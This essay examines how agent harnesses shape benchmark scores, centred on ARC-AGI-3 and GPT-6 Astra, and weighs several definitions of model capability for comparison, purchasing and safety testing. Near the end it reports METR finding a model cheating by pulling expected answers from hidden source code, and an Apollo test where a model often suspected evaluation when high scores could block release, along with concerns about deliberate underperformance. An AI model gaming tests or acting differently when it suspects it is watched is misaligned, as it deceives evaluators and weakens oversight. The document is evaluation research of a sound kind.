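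The higher-scoring runs also cost less at every effort level. Across all of ARC Prize's public and semi-private tests, runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times faster. They used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both harnesses. All 12 runs in the table exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run that still appears in the testing policy.

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did too. The first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard set-up. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the new model made a very large difference even without the adapter. TNW's headline therefore understates the model's contribution.

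### What each score can tell you

The Standard score is better for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions, including how well they write notes for themselves. It poorly predicts what a customer will get from a product that retains the model's reasoning. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to that, but it measures the model together with software its maker designed for it. A company with a mediocre model and very good compaction could therefore outscore one with a better model. The dispute over which score should count as the model's capability extends beyond this benchmark.

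Neither harness puts the model in quite the same position as a human tester. Human testers remembered their thoughts but could not write them down. The Standard harness keeps the model's notes but deletes its thoughts. The adapter keeps both, though in long games it condenses them into a summary.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call the model artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

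### Adding code

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which Fox and colleagues at Duke developed. It writes every action and every resulting grid to a log file and lets the model search the log with code. GPT-6 Astra used the harness to build its own software. For the maze game tu93, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the movements of patrols and a fourth to check predictions against what had happened. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

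Fox and colleagues measured what the log and the code each contributed, using GPT-5.5 on the public games with a limit of 500 actions:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Coding agent with all its usual tools but no log | 24.0% |
| Log, with a tool for reading files only | 23.1% |
| Log, with text search added | 27.2% |
| Log, with Python added as well | 38.3% |
| Log, with tools for writing and editing files too | 41.2% |

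The gain came mostly from combining a complete record with a way to analyse it. The log for a single run could exceed 320,000 lines, so the record was not much use to a model that could only read through it.

The benefit also depended on the game. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. It wrote a simulation of the game and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. In cd82, the paint game, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log, because the current grid shows most of what the player needs to know. Opus 4.7's failure on cd82 in the official harness may therefore have been due more to the model or the lack of coding tools than to the loss of old grids.

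The log also made the size of the context window less important. When Fox and colleagues made Codex summarise its history after 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the version with the log scored 44.3%, slightly above its usual result, while the version without it got worse. Summaries lose details, but the model could recover them from the log when it needed them.

The Duke team had worked on ARC-AGI-3 before its launch, so PRO-LONG might suit that benchmark especially well. Fox and colleagues therefore also tried it on NetHack, an old dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 actions. Over five attempts in the same dungeon, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. PRO-LONG also seems to have overcome the earlier failure on BP35. With Claude Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions, the best results from up to two runs per game averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games.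 That average requires at least 35% on BP35, even if the model scored 100% on the other 24.

Memory and code tools are not enough by themselves, though. In a test that ARC Prize ran in May, OpenClaw had both but scored only 5.2% on the public games. The result appears on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which mostly lists results that the foundation has not checked.

### Scores since September

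Other companies' models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% on November 17. The page gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its score for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the adapter result, so the other scores may not come from the Standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came with a provider adapter.

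These scores barely separate the leading models, so ARC Prize has a practical reason to keep publishing Standard results as well. Smaller models still do poorly on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and a small model from Thinking Machines scored 2.55% in November.

The current policy keeps code execution and other extra tools off by default, and ARC Prize says it will declare any exception. The official leaderboard is meant to exclude systems designed for these games. Those systems have a separate competition, in which entrants must publish their work and the winning systems can run offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with a purpose-built system that scored 72.56%.

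## Should the interface count as part of a model's capability?

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the same network. Quoting only one of these scores as the model's capability means deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much of the surrounding software to count. People use "capability" in at least four senses, and each corresponds to a different value of S(m, h, u, t), the score of model m with interface h and user u on task t.

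### Four definitions

The *common-interface score* is what a model achieves in a simple harness that every model shares:

C_common(m, t) = S(m, h₀, u₀, t).

Here h₀ is the shared harness, and u₀ is a fixed set of instructions that takes the place of a user. ARC Prize measures this with its Standard harness, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for shared harnesses in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*. If two models run in different software, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the models. Even a stray comma in a tool request can affect the score, because one harness counts it as a failure and another repairs it and carries on. A shared harness is like a wind tunnel used to compare two aircraft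 wings, which doesn't reproduce real flight but does show what each wing contributes.

A common harness can suit one model better than another. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 in one harness and lost badly to it in the other, so the choice of harness would have determined which model ranked higher. Zhu and colleagues compare a standard test to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails the exam is unlikely to succeed in practice. GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample. At low reasoning effort, it did poorly in the Standard harness but scored close to 100% with OpenAI's own memory features.

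The *own-setup score* uses the software that the developer had in mind:

C_own(m, t) = S(m, h_m, u₀, t),

where h_m is the kind of harness in which the developer trained the model and now sells it. OpenAI favours this definition. It trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, so a harness that deletes those messages puts the model in a situation for which its training did not prepare it. The trouble is that the developer chooses h_m. A company could bundle its network with a search engine and a library of worked solutions and call the total the model's capability. François Chollet's conditions for ARC-AGI-3 prevent the worst of this, since he accepts only general settings that any customer can use. Open-weight models raise another difficulty, because many of them have no single home harness.

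The *ceiling* is the best result anyone can get within a budget b:

B(m, t, b) = the highest S(m, h, u, t) over all h and u that cost no more than b.

This definition is B from the earlier notation, with the budget made explicit. A clumsy prompt may cause a poor result, so it seems wrong to count that result against the model. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, recommend something close to the ceiling even for comparing models, with each model tested under the conditions that suit it best. However, testers can only find a lower bound, and they may have tried harder with one model than with another. The definition also needs some limit on h, because ARC Prize's demonstration harness, which replays human moves, would give every model a perfect score on the public games.

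The *typical-user score* describes what people achieve with the product:

C_users(m, t) = the average of S(m, h_product, u, t) over the product's users.

Adam Mahdi of the Oxford medical trial leans toward counting the interface when he asks developers to test chatbots on diverse real users. A model's ability to name a condition doesn't help a patient if the model never names it in their conversation. Harding and Sharadin would reply that "the model can do X" and "this person can do X using the model" are different kinds of claims. Either can be true without the other, because a person can fail to use an ability the model has or make up for one it lacks. The typical-user score also rises as users gain experience, which would be odd if it measured a property of an unchanged network.

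### An example in which two models change rank

Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, prepare tax returns for small businesses, and each is scored by the percentage of its returns that have no mistakes. The numbers are invented.

| Definition | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Common-interface score | 62 | 48 |
| Own-setup score | 70 | 76 |
| Ceiling at $20 per return | 88 | 82 |
| Typical-user score | 34 | 62 |

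Alder writes careful notes to itself, so it performs well in a bare harness. Birch depends on its developer's memory software and outperforms Alder when it has that software. An accounting firm that can spend $20 per return builds a harness in which the model checks each figure several times, and Alder benefits more than Birch from the extra checks.

The products also differ. Alder's is an empty chat box, where the 10% of users who describe their business fully get 70 and the rest get 30, for an average of 34. Birch's product asks for missing receipts, so the same two groups get 76 and 60, for an average of about 62.

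The budget can also change the ranking. At $2 per return, the budget might cover only one round of checks, and the best achievable scores might be 72 for Alder and 79 for Birch. A newspaper could therefore call either model more capable and cite accurate figures.

### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin offer a way to decide whether an ability belongs to the model. Roughly, a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They count only the trained network as the model, so the prompt, the harness and even the method of picking the next word are background conditions.

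They suggest a behavioural test for "trying" that implies nothing about intentions. An output counts as an attempt if it changes when relevant details of the question change and stays the same when irrelevant ones do. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer "57" to every question also gets the sum right, but it fails the test because its answer never changes. A harness that replays human moves also fails, since it would make the same moves if the maze changed.

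If successes count only when they come from attempts, the score splits into two factors:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Suppose an untuned model attempts only 20% of plain requests but succeeds at 90% of those, for a score of 18%. If preference tuning raises attempts to 95% and the success rate stays the same, the score rises to 85.5%. GPT-3's reply to the request for a story about a frog was a failure to attempt the task, because it never began the story. Harding and Sharadin see few-shot examples, too, partly as a way to get the model to attempt the right task. They think step-by-step reasoning affects how often attempts succeed.

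Whether an interface produces more attempts or better ones does not settle whether it reveals an ability or supplies one. Step-by-step prompting and a harness with a calculator both make attempts better, but the model does all the working itself in the first case, while the calculator does the sums in the second. The calculator-assisted answers would still pass the behavioural test, since they change with the numbers and not with the wording. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the calculator's sums therefore appear to count as the network's own ability.

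They suggest, as a partial answer, treating a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and treating very complex scaffolding as creating a new model. But they give no threshold for complexity, and they regard the model's boundary as largely a matter of convention. A skill file is only text, so it would presumably remain a background condition. The flood-analysis skill from SkillsBench would then show that the agents could do the analysis all along, even though the skill's writers had told them which statistical distribution to use.

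### Competence and performance

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with infants and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their usual distinction to machines. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when a test asks it to show that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but the cause may be poor control of their hands. In a test that doesn't require skilled hands, babies stare longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall.

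Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some vocabulary but never the grammar, which makes it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Firestone's example for machines is a type of vision network that failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The task had only two possible answers and used simple, clear images, so no obvious obstacle explained the failure.

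When removing an obstacle is impractical, Firestone suggests imposing the machine's limits on people. For example, some vision networks have to choose labels from a fixed list, which makes it less absurd that they give meaningless patterns names such as "crossword puzzle". When researchers made people choose from similar lists, the people's choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

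The same approach would work for ARC-AGI-3. A team of people could play one game as a relay, with a new player for each move who sees only the recent grids and the previous players' notes. If relay teams did much worse than single players, a model's failures with the Standard harness would seem to come less from an inability to solve puzzles than from the harness itself, which would be like the baby's clumsy hands.

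Still, someone has to decide which limits are superficial. Linguists traditionally treat a short working memory as a limit on performance rather than competence, since people who know English grammar can still get lost in a long sentence. By that standard, OpenAI's memory features reveal abilities GPT-6 Astra already had. But ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player learns over many moves, and remembering is part of learning. ARC Prize deliberately let the model decide what to write down. Firestone's distinction can't settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about which competence the games should measure.

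### Dividing the task instead

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) tries to draw the line more formally. It calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal signals as it runs) can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs training to acquire it. The model must also perform well across many similar prompts, so an ability that depends on one exact phrase would not count. This definition is clear enough to use, but large models can learn a new input-output mapping from examples in the prompt, and it would be strange to say that whatever they learn this way was already latent.

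*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) takes a more promising approach, which is to test one step of a task while controlling the steps before it. The model attempts the step in three conditions:

- *Natural capability* is its success rate when it gets no help with the earlier steps.
- *Intrinsic capability* is its success rate when it receives their correct results.
- *Resilience capability* is its success rate when it receives wrong ones.

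SkillsBench did not run this experiment, but the flood task resembles it. The skill supplied the choice of method, and the agents' success with it showed that they could then do the calculation. The self-written skill that gave the wrong units for a 3D scan resembles the third condition.

Asking whether an interface revealed or supplied an ability makes more sense for a single step than for a whole task. But someone still has to divide the task into sensible steps, and a strong model may solve the task using different ones.

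### Testing three dividing lines

Arguments about harnesses often use one of three simpler rules. An addition might count as the model's own if it contains no knowledge of the task, if it also helps on new tasks, or if the model would build it without help. The table applies each rule to cases from earlier sections, and the entries are partly guesses where nobody has run the test.

| Addition | Free of task-specific knowledge? | Helps on new tasks? | Would the model build it? |
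|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Yes | Yes, mainly in mathematics and logic | Reasoning models now do the same unprompted |
| Retained reasoning | Yes | Probably | Only in part, by writing notes |
| Web search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flood-analysis skill | No | Probably, for similar river data | Rarely |
| Maze program written by GPT-6 Astra | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Replay of human moves | No | No | No |

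All three rules exclude the replay harness, but they disagree about most of the rest.

Checking an interface for task-specific knowledge is a good way to catch cheating, but it works less well for general tools. A search engine isn't designed for any one benchmark question, yet it may return a page that contains the answer.

ARC Prize relied on the carry-over rule when it argued that hand-built harnesses succeed only on games their designers have seen. Carry-over shows whether a result is likely to hold elsewhere, which matters a lot to anyone who plans to use the harness, but it doesn't show whether the model or the harness did the work. A calculator helps a model with every new sum, but the calculator still does the arithmetic. Some additions help in only a few cases and contribute nothing to the solution. For example, when a harness prompts a model to continue after a reply hits a length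 limit, only models that write long replies benefit, and they still produce the whole solution.

The best of the three guides to what the model contributes seems to be whether it would build the addition itself. GPT-6 Astra's maze program contained detailed knowledge of one game and was probably useless for any other, but the model had worked out that knowledge by playing. Most people would give a human programmer credit for the same thing. SkillsBench provides evidence in the other direction, since its curated skills gave agents something they could not provide when they wrote their own.

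This rule has awkward consequences too. A model can't write a program without a tool for running code, so some interface has to come first. Even a very capable model can't keep its private reasoning if the harness deletes it. The rule's results also change as models improve, since the strongest ones no longer need the special editing commands that helped GPT-4 Turbo. That seems right for a question about what a particular model can do, but it means the same harness can give one model an ability and save another only a little time.

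### Comparing models

The disagreement narrows once people state what they want the score for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, advises outside testers to choose a harness that fits the claim they intend to make:

| Claim | Harness |
|---|---|
| This system can do tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably have |
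| One system outperforms another | A shared harness, or a fixed set of standard ones chosen in advance |
| The safeguards withstand attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack from the relevant kind of adversary |

Two months later, in its complaint about ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI recommended that people comparing models use tests run with the same settings as its own products. That advice is hard to reconcile with a shared harness unless every company's model gets equivalent features.

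Zhu and colleagues limit their proposal to comparisons between models and want companies to keep competing on the design of agent products. They would standardise how a harness calls the model, stores its history and reads its tool requests, but let each benchmark keep its own tasks and tools. They would also number each version of the standard and not compare scores across versions. According to OpenAI, METR did something similar when it moved its tests to new software, reporting the change and evaluating models again in the new setup.

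Even those who want a common harness disagree about which one to use. OpenAI suggests that an open-source harness such as its own Codex CLI could serve for comparing coding agents. Zhu and colleagues reject such products because a company adapts them to its own models. They argue that running a competitor's model in one tests how well that model works with software designed for another. They recommend smolagents, an open-source framework that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has already used for a shared harness. However, Gundlach and colleagues found large cost differences between the leaderboard's harnesses, which suggests that a harness can still affect results even when its owner is neutral.

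OpenAI's guidance allows running every model in several standard harnesses, which would expose these differences. If Alder beat Birch in all of them, a reader could be fairly confident that the model was the reason. If the order changed, as it did for the two Opus models on CORE-Bench, the reader would learn more from the full table than from an average.

### Choosing a product

Buyers have less need to separate the model from its software because they buy both together. The most relevant figure for a buyer is the average of S(m, h_product, u, t) over their own staff and tasks. In the tax example, a shop owner should choose Birch despite Alder's higher ceiling. An accounting firm with its own programmers might choose Alder if it can afford $20 per return.

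Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from one that holds in a particular deployment. To test the second kind, testers should keep fixed whatever the product fixes and vary only what its users can change. Suppose a bank's chatbot lets customers choose from a menu of 50 questions, and the model has memorised good answers to all of them. The model may have no general ability to explain banking, but it would serve the bank well as long as the menu stayed the same.

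Buyers often can't run a large trial, so they use published scores instead. Replaying real users' requests on a new model, as Jahani and colleagues did with DALL-E prompts, is a cheap intermediate step. It would miss any benefit from users changing how they write, but it at least starts from requests the buyer's staff make.

### Judging danger

Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the harness, rewrite the prompts and try again after each failure. A score based on typical users would therefore understate the risk, and a score from a minimal common interface might too. The ceiling is the right measure, with u limited to the kinds of people who might plausibly attempt the misuse and b limited to what they could spend.

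OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure" when the claim is about capability. Its guidance cites a UK AI Security Institute test of cybersecurity skills in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result was a lower bound. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better in its cybersecurity tests when the harness summarised long histories instead of losing them. The same feature later helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

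A low success rate may not be reassuring either. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then

expected cost per success = c / p.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes counting a problem as within a model's capability only if the model solves it with at least some minimum probability, which excludes lucky guesses. This threshold suits a taxpayer who cannot tell which of 50 returns is correct. It would be a mistake in a safety test if the person misusing the model could easily recognise a successful attempt. If each attempt costs $100 and works 2% of the time, that person would pay $5,000 per success on average.

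Testers can also overstate danger. OpenAI warns that a test with far more resources than any realistic attacker would make a problem look likelier or more severe than it is. Scoring mistakes can have the same effect. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

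| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The model and the harness were the same in all three rows, so t has to specify the scoring rule as well as the task. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and it relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend in AI progress when it judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement.

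### What safety frameworks and the EU code require

These judgments affect how a company protects a model, because developers' safety frameworks require stronger safeguards at higher capability levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the small and cheap Luna, as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None of them reached that level for AI self-improvement. If testing with a weak harness had missed an ability, the company could have rated a model too low and released it with inadequate safeguards.

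Under these frameworks, developers are therefore supposed to measure something close to a model's maximum capability. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI aims to measure what a realistic adversary could extract, using the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, also called for testing models without the safety training that might hide their abilities, and with enough resources to reflect realistic attackers.

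The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a similar standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. The methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The code therefore combines the ceiling with something nearer to the own-setup score. A company that tested only its own chat product would meet the requirement on expected use but could easily miss the one on misuse.

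The code's examples of elicitation include better prompts, tools, harnesses and more computing time, as well as fine-tuning, which changes the network itself. A test that uses fine-tuning measures both the network and what other people could easily turn it into. That makes sense for a model with downloadable weights, since anyone can retrain it. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned network as a new model, but they accept that an ability gained with very little extra training is indirect evidence about the original.

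The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what eight developers had reported about how they elicit their models' capabilities. The practices listed include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results in which a model gets five attempts at a task. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission describes the code as voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2, 2026.

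Refusals also complicate testing, because a model that refuses a dangerous request, or fails on purpose, has not shown that it couldn't do the task. Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding outputs that are not attempts and measuring success among the rest. OpenAI's guidance asks testers to check for both refusals and deliberate failure. It describes a test by Apollo, an evaluation company, in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in a control condition. Its honest performance is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears of how it would behave when it saw no sign of a test.

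If a filter blocked every harmful answer, the product could not give one, though the network inside it still could. Harding and Sharadin would say that the filter only masks the network's ability. A company that wants to know whether the public can safely use its chatbot should test it with the filter on. To decide how carefully to guard the weights against theft, it should test the network with the filter off, because a thief would run it that way.
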